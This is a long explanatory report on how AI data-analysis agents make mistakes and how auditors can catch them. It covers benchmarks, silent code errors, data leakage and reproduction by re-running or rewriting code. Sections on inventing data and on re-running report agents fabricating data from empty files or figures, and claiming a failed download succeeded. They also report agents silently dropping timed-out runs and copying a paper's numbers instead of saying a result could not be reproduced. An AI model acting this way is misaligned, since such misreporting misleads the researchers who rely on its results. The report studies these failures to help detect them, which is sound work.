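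### Messy data

Agents also do worse when the data need repair. In the DS-STAR audit, the agent scored 58.8% on DA-Code's machine-learning tasks but 33.6% on its data-cleaning tasks. Twelve of the brain-imaging tasks contained faults such as corrupted images, and some of these faults don't trigger a software error. When given the protocol, the three best closed models solved every other task, so any points they lost came from these 12.

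This is a reason to be cautious about low error rates from clean data. For example, the eye-hospital dataset had already been cleaned by hand, and Wu, Fu and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for raw data. A researcher's own files are often more like the damaged brain scans, except that nobody has listed the faults in advance.

### The model and its settings

Many of these tests used models that newer ones have since overtaken, and results for the newer models are mixed. Following a brain imaging protocol is nearly a solved problem for Claude Opus 5.5. But in *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra all scored only about 45 to 51 out of 100 on 200 scientific tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored around 20. The agents had to collaborate with a simulated researcher who held some of the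 context, and many tasks involved designing experiments or writing scientific software instead of analysing data. GPT-6 Astra also ran at low reasoning effort, which may have lowered its score.

A model's error rate can depend heavily on its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before it acts. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business data, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose 17.0 points from low to medium effort, another 5.9 at high and another 4.0 at extra-high. The total gain of almost 27 points was much larger than the model's lead over each of its three closest competitors, which was 8 to 10 points. A published error rate therefore means little unless the effort setting is reported with it.

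The program around the model matters as well. Yan and colleagues ran six existing agents on KramaBench with the same DeepSeek model, and the scores ranged from 0.158 to 0.532. Switching DS-STAR to GPT-5.6 Luna raised its score by less than 0.05, so on this benchmark the choice of agent mattered much more than this change of model. The company hosting the model also made a difference in the fisheries test, where Kimi K2 did much better when the researchers sent its requests only to the best-performing providers.

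### Whether one reference answer is fair

Early benchmarks such as HumanEval (2021) judged AI-written code mainly by whether it passed tests. Data analysis is harder to score because a correct answer can take several forms and experts may disagree about which answers are correct. Most benchmarks still compare the agent's answer with a single reference, so part of the measured error can come from the benchmark rather than the agent.

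Necula measured this effect directly. In the first version of the Eurostat test, the instructions did not say how to label the entries in a ranking or whether to write a unit as a code or in words. The scoring program accepted only one form and marked any other wrong, even when the data and numbers were right. Once the instructions specified the format, the success rate with a description of the codes and error feedback rose by 23.4 percentage points, to 76.7%. Adding the description of the codes had raised the rate by about as much.

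The retry results in the same test are another reason to be cautious about small benchmarks. With the description and only one attempt, Claude Sonnet 5 got 46 of 90 runs exactly right. With up to three attempts it got 69 right, whether or not it saw what had gone wrong in a failed attempt. But retries produced only 14 of the 23 extra correct answers with that feedback and 10 without it. The rest came from more first attempts being right, using the same prompt as the single-attempt runs, which looks like luck. Some retries also made up for the test's safety filter, which had rejected 15 of the 90 single-attempt programs for importing a standard Python module.

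Other benchmarks have faults in their tasks or answer keys. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a scientific data analysis benchmark whose creators confirmed them. The defects include tasks that no agent could solve and scoring code that rejects correct solutions. According to the title of *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data-engineering benchmark, such problems make agents look less capable than they are.

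Two competent analysts can get slightly different numbers even when neither makes a mistake. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which trains agents to test hypotheses, uses R partly because Python's statistical packages often have different default settings, for instance for standard errors that allow for unequal variance. A benchmark whose reference answer comes from R could therefore mark a reasonable Python analysis wrong unless it accepts such differences.

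Measured error rates also depend on whether researchers score an agent's steps or its final report. In some *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) cases, the agent has to recognise that an analysis should not go ahead. In a sample of these cases, 17% were correct under strict scoring of the steps, while experts who judged the reports rated 50% correct. The results differ because an agent can run an invalid calculation and then leave it out of its conclusions. Where the analysis should go ahead, strict scoring gave the higher figure, 90% compared with the experts' 75%.

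A reference answer can also make an agent look better than it is. The published eye-hospital analysis did not account for some measurements coming from the same patient, and several of its variables violated an assumption of the statistical model. The agents repeated these weaknesses without checking for them, but they were not penalized because their results were compared with the published numbers. When the researchers later asked for such checks, the agents carried them out in 17 of 18 runs. Old benchmarks may also overstate the ability of newer models whose training data included the tasks, so Yan and colleagues also tested an older model, GPT-4.1 mini.

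AI agents are wrong most often when the answer is a judgement. Zhong and colleagues took 36 claims from three published studies of Alzheimer's disease and had agents decide from the raw data whether each was supported, contradicted or undetermined. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each assessed every claim three times. In all 18 runs, the code reproduced the reported numbers and passed checks for processing errors. Yet each model's judgements matched the experts' reference answers in only 79 of 108 cases (73.1%).

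Each model's 29 disagreements with the experts were all about whether the evidence was strong enough for a definite answer. Neither model called a supported claim contradicted, or the reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 was too certain in 18 cases and too cautious in 11, while GPT-6 Astra was too certain in seven and too cautious in 22. In one case, six of 36 people with two markers of Alzheimer's disease developed dementia, compared with two of more than 340 people without them. The experts counted the claim as supported, but GPT-6 Astra called it undetermined all three times because so few people had developed dementia. A careful human reviewer might well have said the same, so not all 29 disagreements are clearly errors in the data analysis.

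## How code that runs without errors gives wrong results

A script stops with an error when the computer reaches an instruction it cannot carry out. The computer can carry out an instruction to load the wrong year or divide by the wrong number, so these mistakes produce no error message. People made such mistakes long before AI wrote code. Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*, recalls that the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff left five countries out of an average in a spreadsheet. AI agents make similar mistakes, and can make them at any stage of an analysis.

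### Choosing the data

An agent can analyse the wrong file without detecting the mistake. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked an agent built on GPT-5 for the main findings from data at a web address. The address returned a "not found" error. The agent tried a few variants and then Google's address for cached copies, which returned an ordinary search page. Its first attempt to read this page as a table failed, but splitting the columns at tabs produced a table with 18 rows and one column. The agent recorded that it had fetched the data successfully and then described them. Anyone who opened the saved file would have seen the problem at once.

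Filters can fail just as quietly. Yan and colleagues give the example of a country column that contains only the values "USA" and "Canada". A filter for "United States" matches no rows, so a script that adds up sales reports zero. That might look odd enough for someone to investigate. A filter with two countries is more dangerous:

```
df[df.country.isin(["United States", "Canada"])].sales.mean()
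```

This line calculates the mean for Canada alone, but the script reports it as the mean for both countries. If the Canadian mean is 60, the United States mean is 100, and both countries have the same number of rows, the script reports 60 instead of 80. Listing every value in the column would expose the mistake, but checking the first few rows might not, because "United States" could first appear further down. Yan and colleagues' system therefore rejects a filter value only once it has the complete list.

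An agent can also drop part of the data it was supposed to use. *BixBench3* has a separate label for runs that analysed fewer samples or conditions than the task specified, even if the smaller analysis ran correctly. A researcher who knows how many rows to expect can catch this kind of mistake by checking the row count after each filter.

### Merging and cleaning

In the clinic example, a merge tripled some patients' rows, and a row count would have revealed the error. Stata's `merge m:m` command can go wrong without changing the number of rows. It allows identifiers to repeat in both tables and pairs the matching rows in the order they appear. Suppose one table lists Ana and then Ben, who are in the same family, and a second table has a test score for each of them. The command `merge m:m family` gives Ana the first score in the second table and Ben the second. If the scores are sorted from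 highest to lowest, the children may get each other's scores. The merged table still has two rows, and the family's average is correct, but any comparison between the children is wrong. Merging by both family and child would prevent this.

The command `duplicates drop id, force` is also risky. Singh and colleagues explain that it keeps the first record for each identifier and deletes the rest. If a clinic entered a patient's score as 10 and later added a corrected record with a score of 20, the script would keep the 10. But the same command would have repaired the merged clinic table, because each patient's extra rows had the same score. A researcher should therefore list the records that share an identifier but differ in other columns before deleting any.

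Merges can also lose rows. An inner join keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables, and Yan and colleagues describe an agent that lost a year of data this way. If a table of hospital admissions covers 2018 to 2022 but the population table has no entry for 2020, an inner join removes 2020 from the admission rates. The script then reports an average over four years instead of five, leaving out the first year of the pandemic. Listing the years in the data before and after the merge would reveal the gap.

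The opposite happens when a merge has no matching rule at all, as with the two top-five rankings that became a table of 25 rows. The agent had paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other:

```
a.merge(b, how="cross")      # 25 rows
a.merge(b, on="rank")        # 5 rows
```

Each row of the longer table looks normal, but a reader can no longer tell which entries share a rank. Counting the rows also exposes this problem.

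### Calculating

Many wrong percentages come from a wrong denominator. In Marginally Interesting's *Coding Agents doing Science... not well*, a data scientist describes an agent that added a 30-second time limit to a simulation without being asked. Nine of the 20 runs hit the limit, and the agent's summary left them out. If eight of the remaining 11 runs had succeeded, the success rate would have been 73% among finished runs but 40% among all runs. The missing runs are also unlikely to be typical, since a time limit removes the slowest ones. Printing the number of cases behind each percentage makes a wrong denominator easy to see.

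Particle physics analysts give each recorded collision a weight. *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (2025) lists "all data weights = 0" as a category of error. With this error, the collisions remain in the file but add nothing to a weighted total.

Unit errors are harder to notice when they affect every value equally. A molecule of deuterium gas contains two atoms, so a script that counts molecules where the analysis calls for atoms reports half the correct amount. Correlations and significance tests come out the same as they would with the correct values, because halving all the values also halves their standard errors. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the results with a known total or check the units in the data's documentation.

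Sign conventions caused some of the failures in a July 2026 test in lattice quantum chromodynamics, which calculates the behaviour of quarks on a grid of points in space and time. In *LQCDMASTER*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on GPT-5.4 write code for 70 calculations. All the scripts were valid and completed their test runs. The researchers then compared the output with that of code handwritten by experts. In 63 cases, the numbers agreed to within about 10⁻¹², which is as close as the computer's arithmetic allows. In three others, every number had the right magnitude but the opposite sign.

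An overall sign is often a matter of convention, so those three scripts were not necessarily wrong. The sign cancels if a physicist divides one value by another from the same run, but not if she adds the output to results from code with the opposite convention. The other four failures were more serious because no change of convention made the numbers agree. They involved baryons, which are particles made of three quarks, such as the proton. These scripts had also passed checks of the code itself.

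When Gao and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 56 of the 70 results matched, three had the wrong sign and 11 failed in other ways. Many of these failures came from assigning the wrong types of quark, which produced a valid calculation of a different quantity. Comparing results with a trusted reference exposes such mistakes, but new research often has none. For one new calculation, the researchers compared the agent's code with an independently written version, and the results agreed within statistical uncertainty.

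### Modelling

Singh and colleagues give an example in which a comment describes one kind of standard error and the code computes another:

```
* cluster standard errors at the village level
regress income treated, vce(robust)
```

The option that matches the comment is `vce(cluster village)`. Clustering allows for the fact that people in the same village tend to resemble each other, so 20 neighbours provide less information than 20 unrelated people. Suppose a programme treats whole villages of 20 people, and the correlation between neighbours' incomes is 0.1. The variance of the estimated effect is then about 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9 times what it would be for unrelated people, so the standard error is about 1.7 times as large. An estimated effect of 2 with a robust standard error of 0.8 is 2.5 standard errors from zero and looks significant. With a clustered standard error of 1.36, it is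 only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, which most journals would not call significant. Both options give an estimate of 2, so checking the estimate would not reveal the mistake.

Seascapemodels found something similar in the fisheries test, where some agents drew attractive growth curves but calculated the confidence intervals with the wrong method.

A model can also lack a term it needs. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Idaho National Laboratory with Claude Code on a published model of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in fusion research. Radiation damage in a ceramic traps tritium, and heating the ceramic repairs the damage and releases the tritium. The agent left out the term for this repair, where the published paper was ambiguous. The simulation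 ran but overestimated the amount of trapped tritium. Automated checks did not catch the omission, and the team found it only through human review and extensive testing. An independent programmer working from the same paper might have left out the same term.

### Data leakage

Many studies train a model to predict an outcome and then measure its accuracy on test data the model has not seen. *Data leakage* occurs when information from the test data gets into training, which makes the model look more accurate than it would be on new cases. According to *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026), researchers have identified leakage errors in 648 published papers across 30 fields.

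Suppose a dataset has 100 patients, 10 of them ill. Because the model has so few ill patients to learn from, an agent copies their rows until each one appears nine times. There are now 90 ill rows and 90 healthy ones, which the agent splits at random into equal halves for training and testing:

```
balanced = copy_ill_patients(patients)
train, test = split(balanced)
```

A model that only memorises would predict "ill" for anyone whose measurements exactly match those of an ill patient in the training half, and "healthy" for everyone else. Each ill row in the test half has eight other copies, and more than 99% of the time at least one of them is in the training half. The model therefore gets more than 99% of the test rows right, but it is useless because it would miss every ill patient whose measurements were not in the training half.

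The fix is to split the 100 patients first and copy rows only in the training half. The model then detects none of the ill patients in the test half, and its accuracy drops to about 90%, the same as calling everyone healthy. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites a study in which researchers demonstrated this effect on birth data, using a method that creates near-copies of rare cases instead of exact ones.

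In a subtler example of leakage, from Samsonau, code rescales the training and test data using the mean and standard deviation of both sets combined. If the training values are 1, 2 and 3 and the test value is 10, the training mean is 2 but the combined mean is 4, so the test value affects the rescaled training data. This usually inflates accuracy less than copied patients do. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that agents often write code with this fault and that it is common in code from Kaggle, a site for prediction competitions. Competitors there want to do well on one fixed test set, so they have less reason to care about new cases.

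Reusing the test data is another form of leakage, which *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) calls multi-test leakage. The risk is higher with agents because they can revise a model and check its test score many times in a few minutes. If an agent tries 20 useless models on 100 yes-or-no cases, the best will typically get about 59 right by luck. A second test set that the agent cannot use until the end would show that this model is no better than guessing.

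### Inventing data

When an agent cannot get the data it needs, it sometimes makes them up. In a second project, reported in May 2026, Bhave and colleagues asked OpenAI's Codex to read numbers off the curves in a published figure showing how much deuterium escaped from tungsten samples as they warmed up. The agent captured some of the trends but ignored some data points and made up others, and it expressed no doubt about the result. The team had to extract the data by hand. If they had kept the agent's numbers, they would have tested their simulation partly against made-up measurements. Plotting the extracted points over the original figure is a simple way to find invented ones.

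*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that partly invented the input to a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. The agent's tool for reading web pages returned a message that the necessary numbers were in images it could not read, and that it would not estimate them. The agent then assumed in its code that the control group had gained about 2,800 grams, and worked out means for the other groups from fragments of text. One reported effect had a p-value of 0.047, which is meaningless if the means behind it were guesses. The agent did use some genuine values, and comments in the script called the step a reconstruction, so a person who read the code could have found it.

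An agent can invent an entire dataset or result. In *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), agents received a sensor data file that contained nine column names and no readings. Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows and gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C. Every model in the test invented data in all three tasks with empty files. *PRBench* (2026), which tests agents on reproducing physics papers, found that some agents wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors or slow performance, and then made up output in the required format. In one task, several of the resulting figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

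The empty files were a test of honesty, so these results do not show that agents usually invent data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* found fabricated results to be rare. But invented values can be hard to spot, especially when they are nearly right. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports that an Earth-science agent gave a city's distance from the coast as about 392 kilometres, which was roughly correct, although its data did not contain that distance. Early versions of the system also published made-up climate records and cited real datasets as their source. Its developers now ban such substitutes and require a tool that cannot reach its data to report a failure and name what is missing.

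### Why agents make these mistakes silently

Requests for an analysis usually leave some choices open, and agents tend to make those choices without telling the user. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ambig-DS* by removing information from 51 prediction tasks. In a bicycle rental task, for example, they renamed the target column from "count" to "val_1", added a plausible alternative called "val_2", and asked the agent to predict the "value". On such tasks, five models predicted the wrong column 39% to 63% of the time.

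A coin flip would be wrong half the time, so those rates mostly show that the agents were guessing. It matters more that they rarely told the user. At most 4% of any model's final answers presented its choice as an assumption that the user could change. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the ambiguity in its working in 64% of runs, but none of its final answers invited a correction. *SciIntegrity-Bench* describes similar behaviour, in which an agent identifies a flaw in its method, often in a code comment, and carries on.

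The agents did much better when they could ask one question. GPT-5.4 predicted the right column in 71% of runs, compared with 27% when it could not ask. But Stoisser and colleagues could not find a prompt that made the agents ask only when they needed to. Prompts that encouraged questions led to many unnecessary ones. With a more cautious prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked about scoring when a task didn't say how predictions would be scored, although the scoring method affects which predictions are best. Newer models may be better at judging when to ask. Researchers can already prevent many of these guesses by naming the outcome, the population and the measure of success in their requests.

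Another possible explanation, from the data scientist at Marginally Interesting, is that agents have learned to work like software engineers, who treat the absence of an error message as success. His agent presented an error rate of 1% as a good result, but he then found that the category had only five data points. This is one person's impression, but it would explain why, in the tests by Galiani and colleagues, letting agents revise their code helped much less with silent failures than with those that produced an error message.

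An agent trying to remove error messages can create silent failures, for example by loosening a merge command. Similarly, the agent in *Agent Meltdowns* kept changing how it read a web page until the software accepted it.

Long sessions may make this worse. *PRBench* suggests that agents gradually drift from their original instructions and settle for output in the right format. An agent can also keep following an old instruction where it no longer applies. The data scientist suspects that his agent added the 30-second limit because he had earlier warned it against slow database queries.

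### What an auditor needs to find them

Some silent mistakes are visible to anyone who can read the script. For others, the auditor also needs the data or knowledge of the field.

| What the auditor needs | Examples of mistakes she can find |
|---|---|
| The code alone | Comments that contradict the code; test data used in training; invented values typed into the script |
| The code and the data | Filter values that match nothing; wrongly paired or missing rows after a merge; an empty file or a web page in place of the data |
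| Knowledge of the field | Wrong sign conventions; missing terms in a model; the wrong population or denominator |

Reading code can expose mistakes that ordinary checking software misses. Samsonau found a published speech-synthesis program that lets the user set a random seed but never uses it. The seed is meant to make the program's random split of the data repeatable. Ordinary linters, which scan code for common faults, accept such code because every line is valid.

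As with the clinic merge, an auditor reading the code may suspect an error but need the data to confirm it. Singh and colleagues' review tool flags `merge m:m` and forced removal of duplicates as serious risks, but it does not open the data, so it cannot determine whether they did any harm. Even the data may not show which standard errors are right, because that depends on how the researchers chose people for treatment. Good documentation can make up for some of the knowledge an auditor lacks. For example, an auditor from another field can catch a unit error if a codebook gives the units of each column.

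Yan and colleagues' results suggest that mistakes about what to analyse are the hardest to find by inspecting the data. Their system compares an agent's operations with the file contents already read. Its rate of wrong transformations was 70% lower than DS-STAR's, but its rate of wrong scope or selection was only 11% lower. A program can detect that two tables have no matching rule much more easily than it can detect that the researcher meant a different group of people.

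## What running the code again can show

Besides reading a script, an auditor can run it again on the same data, run it on data whose correct answer she knows, or write new code for the same analysis and compare the results. Researchers may call any of these "reproducing" an analysis, but they catch different mistakes.

| What the auditor does | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
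| Runs the same code on the same data | Reported numbers that the code does not produce; missing files or software; manual steps that nobody wrote down | Any mistake that gives the same wrong number every time |
| Runs the same code on data with a known answer | Wrong formulas, denominators and signs; data leakage | The wrong file or population; mistakes that the test data do not trigger |
| Writes new code from the description | Mistakes made in only one version; gaps in the description | Misreadings that both versions share; faults in the data |

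### The same code on the same data

The World Bank's *PRWP Reproducibility Protocol* describes how reviewers formally re-run the code for the bank's working papers. They check that the authors have supplied all the code, data and instructions, then run the code in a clean environment, without the software and settings on the authors' computers. They record any changes they make and compare the output with the manuscript.

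A re-run like this can expose figures left over from an earlier version of the script, as well as results from code an agent never saved. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) noticed that GPT-5.4 mostly ran pieces of Python directly, while GLM-5 wrote scripts to disk first. If an agent removes outliers in an unsaved piece of code, the script it hands over may not reproduce the result it reported. A researcher can check this in a few minutes by running the whole script in a new session.

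### The record for human-written code

Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) reported the audit mentioned earlier in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*. A team of researchers re-ran the code for each of 110 articles from 12 leading journals. About 85% of the articles were computationally reproducible, but 26 had coding errors. Ten had errors in the control variables, eight in the sample, five in the main explanatory variable and four in the outcome.

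The number of articles with errors is probably higher than 26. Nearly all the articles came with cleaned data, but only about 30% also came with the raw data and the cleaning code. For the others, the re-run started from files the authors had already merged and cleaned. If the clinic researchers shared only their merged table of 120 rows and the code that takes the means, a re-run would reproduce the difference of 3.29 exactly. An auditor could not read the merge code, but could still find the mistake by looking for repeated patient numbers.

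The 85% figure is also favourable because these journals require authors to share data and code, and most have a data editor who re-runs the code before publication. The teams also fixed wrong file paths and installed missing software without counting either problem as a failure.

The World Bank's *A Milestone for Open Science*, published in June 2026, reports that only one in five packages of data and code reproduces the exact results on first review. The bank explains that many of its authors had never had to consider whether their code would run on another computer, without their own file paths, installed software and undocumented manual steps. The average package goes through more than two rounds of revision.

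The American Economic Association (AEA) has a similar record. Only 31 (8%) of the 404 manuscripts it had conditionally accepted needed no changes to their packages, according to Vilhuber and Cavanagh's *Report of the AEA Data Editor* (2025), cited by Singh and colleagues. The AEA Data Editor says that most papers need no more than two rounds of checks.

These low rates do not mean that most of the results were wrong. A correct analysis fails a re-run, and would go back to its author, if it looks for a file in a folder that exists only on the author's laptop. The package with the faulty clinic merge, however, could pass on the first attempt.

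Outside journals with such rules, researchers often cannot re-run an analysis. *Research-grade AI* (Weech, 2026) summarises results published in April 2026 by SCORE, a project involving 865 researchers. From a sample of 600 social science papers, the project could test only 143. It reproduced the results of 74% of these at least approximately and 54% precisely. The precise reproductions covered about 77 papers, or 13% of the original sample. Papers that shared both data and code were reproduced most often.

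### How agents have made re-running cheap

Teams in Brodeur and colleagues' study spent an average of 13 working days on each article, including time spent trying alternative analyses. An agent can do the routine part of this work much faster. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) built an AI workflow that retrieves a paper's files, sets up the software, runs the code and compares the output with the published tables. They applied it to 384 political science studies containing 3,382 statistical models. Only 251 of the studies had an accessible package, but 237 of those (94%) reproduced in full.

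*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* uses a benchmark, *SocSci-Repro-Bench*, to test whether agents can do this work reliably. The benchmark draws 221 tasks from 54 papers. Before including a result, the researchers ran the original code three times by hand and confirmed that the output was identical, to avoid blaming agents for faults in the code. They also added ten tasks that no one could complete because data or code were missing.

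Across all the tasks, Claude Code was right 93.4% of the time and Codex 62.1%. Codex failed to produce an answer for 17.8% of the tasks. Many of the packages were missing software or used file paths from the author's computer, and Claude Code fixed these problems every time. Claude Code did about as well on papers published after its training data ended, so it probably had not just memorised the results.

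Even Claude Code would raise quite a few false alarms in an audit. It got every task right for only 78% of the papers, although people had already reproduced the results. A researcher who used it to check 100 similar papers could expect at least one wrong number for about 22 of them. Claude Code always returned an answer, so she would have no error messages to help her spot the wrong numbers and would need to investigate each mismatch before blaming the paper.

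An agent that reruns the code can also give false reassurance. When the agents had only the data and code, they correctly identified all ten impossible tasks in every run. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's success on these tasks fell to 63.3% (19 of 30 runs) and Codex's to 90%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not reproduce it. Across the whole benchmark, having the paper raised Claude Code's score slightly, to 94.5%. An auditor can avoid most of this risk by keeping the paper from the agent and comparing the numbers herself or with an ordinary program.

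The effort a re-run takes also depends on how well the original code is organised. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) describes three case studies in computer networking, molecular simulation and genomics. The researchers estimated that an agent reduced their effort to between a quarter and a sixth of what it would otherwise have been. The model fees cost about $34. But in the genomics study, the agent could reproduce on its own only the stages that ran under formal workflow software. An expert had to explain how the loose scripts fitted together. The researchers concluded that better-organised files would have helped more than a better model.

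### Data with a known answer

An auditor can test whether a script is correct as well as reproducible by running it on invented data with a known answer and checking whether it returns that answer.

For the clinic trial, the auditor could invent 50 treated people and 50 controls, with 40 people in each group scoring 10 and the other ten scoring 20. Both groups then have a mean of 12, so the script should report a difference of 0. If everyone has one visit, the faulty script reports 0 and passes. If the ten treated people with high scores have three visits each, it reports 14.29 − 12 = 2.29, and the auditor finds the mistake. The invented data must therefore contain whatever triggers the mistake, and an auditor who does not know that some patients came back for monitoring may not think to include extra visits.

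She can also alter the real data, which already contain such complications. A common method is to shuffle the outcomes at random, which destroys any real relationship. This would expose the leakage in the earlier example, in which an agent copied the rows of ill patients before splitting the data. If the auditor assigns the ten "ill" labels to patients at random, no model can predict illness in new patients better than chance, but the faulty script would still report more than 99% accuracy.

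Shuffling would not expose the clinic merge, however. If the auditor assigns people to the treated and control groups at random, the patients with three visits are equally likely to land in either group, so the script's reported difference averages 0 over many shuffles, as a correct script's would. Adding 5 points to every treated person's score would not expose the merge either, because the reported difference rises by exactly 5, from 3.29 to 8.29, and a correct script's result would rise by the same amount.

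Some mistakes show up only when the script is run on many simulated datasets. In the earlier example of a programme that treats whole villages, the script used the wrong kind of standard error, which was too small by a factor of about 1.7. The auditor could simulate 1,000 such programmes that have no effect, making neighbours' incomes as similar as they are in reality. A correct script would find a significant effect in about 50 of them, as expected at the usual 5% threshold, while the faulty script would find one in about 250 of the 1,000. Writing such a simulation used to take a researcher some time, but an agent can do it quickly.

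An agent that writes a script and also invents the test data may make the same mistake in both. If it expects a country column to contain "United States", it will probably use that spelling in the invented data. Its filter will work in the test but fail on the real data, which use "USA". Testing on invented data also cannot reveal that a script loads the wrong file, because the invented data replace that file.

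An auditor doesn't need to invent data when trusted results already exist. Gao and colleagues, for instance, could compare an agent's physics code with code that experts had written by hand. Auditors can also compare results with published findings, but some of those are wrong, as the 26 articles with coding errors show.

### Writing the analysis again

Re-implementation can catch mistakes that a re-run repeats. Researchers in the study by Brodeur and colleagues rewrote 23 analyses, mostly in different statistical software. Ten gave identical results, ten showed small differences and three showed major ones. Small differences do not always indicate mistakes, since statistical packages can differ in how they round numbers and generate random numbers. In one study, even using a different version of the same software changed the size and significance of some estimates.

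Only five teams rewrote an analysis without looking at the original code. This matters because someone who translates a script line by line is likely to copy its mistakes. An agent asked to "rewrite this Stata script in R" is also being asked to translate, and would probably reproduce the faulty clinic merge.

Kohler and colleagues tested whether agents could re-implement the analyses in 48 economics and political science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced. A language model first extracted a description of the methods from each paper, leaving out the results, and copied each table with the numbers blanked out. In early versions of the test, agents that could see the results had often just copied them. An agent then received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and wrote new Python code to fill in the tables. A program compared each number with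 the published one.

The researchers compared seven combinations of a model and the program that runs it. Depending on the combination, 78% to 91% of the regression coefficients that agents produced had the same sign as the published ones. Guessing that every coefficient was positive would have been right 68% of the time, so the sign alone is a fairly weak test. More than 80% of the coefficients from the best combination, GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, also fell within the published 95% confidence intervals, as did more than half of those from the worst. These figures exclude the coefficients that agents failed to produce, about 18% on average.

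When a table differed too much from the original, another agent compared the two sets of code and looked for the cause. It most often attributed the difference to the paper, which had left out or misdescribed something the original code did, and next most often to mistakes by the agent that wrote the new code. In one case, the paper did not say which numbers its data used for political parties. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrats, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly chose 200. In other cases, the numbers differed only because the paper reported dollars and the data were in cents.

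Re-implementation tests the written description as much as the code. If an agent cannot reproduce the reported number, the original code may be wrong, or the paper may have omitted a detail that any outsider would need. Both problems are worth finding before publication, and the author can usually fix an omission with one sentence.

Cancer research gave a similar picture. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol write new code for 20 papers that used SEER, a large US cancer registry. It reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 individual claims, with rates for single papers ranging from 53.3% to 99.5%. The researchers then classified the 420 claims that it failed to reproduce:

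| Cause | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or changed data | 251 | 59.8% |
| Agent's own mistakes | 48 | 11.4% |
| Analysis not fully described | 47 | 11.2% |
| Original software unavailable | 28 | 6.7% |
| Cause not found | 26 | 6.2% |
| Suspected scoring mistakes | 20 | 4.8% |

Known mistakes by the agent thus affected only about 2% of all the claims. Missing data were a much bigger problem. For example, the registry dropped Detroit from its standard releases in April 2022, so nobody can rebuild some of the older patient groups exactly from the current files. Auditors can't use a mismatch in such a case to judge the quality of the original code.

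Agreement with the original results can also be misleading. The cancer agent had the published paper, including its results, which may have influenced its choices. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) warns that a language model that agrees closely with the original findings may have followed the paper more closely than a human analyst would, without being more accurate.

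Whether a rerun reproduces a result also depends on how closely the numbers must match. Liu and colleagues counted a number as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published one. The wrong inequality in the eye-hospital study excluded only 3.1% of the eyes, so this rule would have counted the wrong total as a match. A tolerance makes sense for estimates that involve random draws, but an auditor should normally expect the number of patients or rows to match exactly.

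### Rewriting the analysis in three languages

Because agents write code cheaply, a researcher could have them write an analysis separately in Stata, R and Python and trust the result if all three versions agree. Galiani and colleagues found that agents failed on about 3% of econometric tasks. If the three versions failed independently at that rate, all three would fail in 0.0027% of cases (0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03), or about one in 37,000.

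But the versions are not independent if they start from the same misunderstanding. Suppose 2 percentage points of the 3% error rate come from a misreading of the task that all three versions share. All three then fail together at least 2% of the time, about 740 times as often as in the first calculation. Writing the analysis three times has reduced the researcher's risk of a wrong answer only from 3% to about 2%.

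In this example, adding the third language would lower the joint failure rate only from about 2.01% to about 2.0001%. The second version already catches nearly all the mistakes that are not shared, and no number of further versions will catch the shared ones.

The split between 2 points and 1 is an illustration, but agents do make the same mistakes as each other, as they did with the inequality in the eye-hospital study. Switching languages might not have helped there, because the wrong symbol is as easy to write in R as in Python. Kohler and colleagues also found that agents received similar grades on the same papers more often than expected by chance, especially when their models came from the same company.

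Three versions can also all be wrong but give different results. One table in the test by Kohler and colleagues reported estimates of how much of an effect worked through an intermediate cause. All seven combinations departed from the original analysis, and at least six replaced its procedure with a simpler calculation. The calculations differed, however, so an auditor comparing the results would probably have noticed a problem. A shared mistake is more dangerous when it produces the same number, as the wrong inequality did.

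Rewriting the code in another language can expose mistakes that depend on the software. In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, Stata's `merge m:m` returned two rows but could swap the children's scores. The standard merge commands in R and Python would pair each child with both scores and return four rows. An auditor would find the problem by comparing the row counts. Changing languages would not expose the error in the clinic merge, which adds the same extra rows in all three.

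Results can disagree even when the code contains no mistakes. Agents may make different but reasonable analytic choices, and even repeated runs of the same agent can give noticeably different coefficients.

A researcher who can make only one extra version should make it as independent as possible. She can use a model from another company, hide the original code and results from it, and ask it to list every assumption it makes about the data. It would help even more if a colleague who knows the study wrote new instructions from the research plan. If the original instructions call for attaching the visits table but omit that some patients came back for monitoring, every agent that receives them may make the same bad merge. A colleague who remembers the extra visits would probably tell the agent to keep one row per patient.

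## Whether people who read the code notice its mistakes

Running faulty code again repeats its mistakes. A person who reads the code may spot them, but in two early experiments, published in 2026, programmers let through 51% and 61% of the mistakes in code from AI tools. They were usually confident in their judgement.

### What researchers say they do

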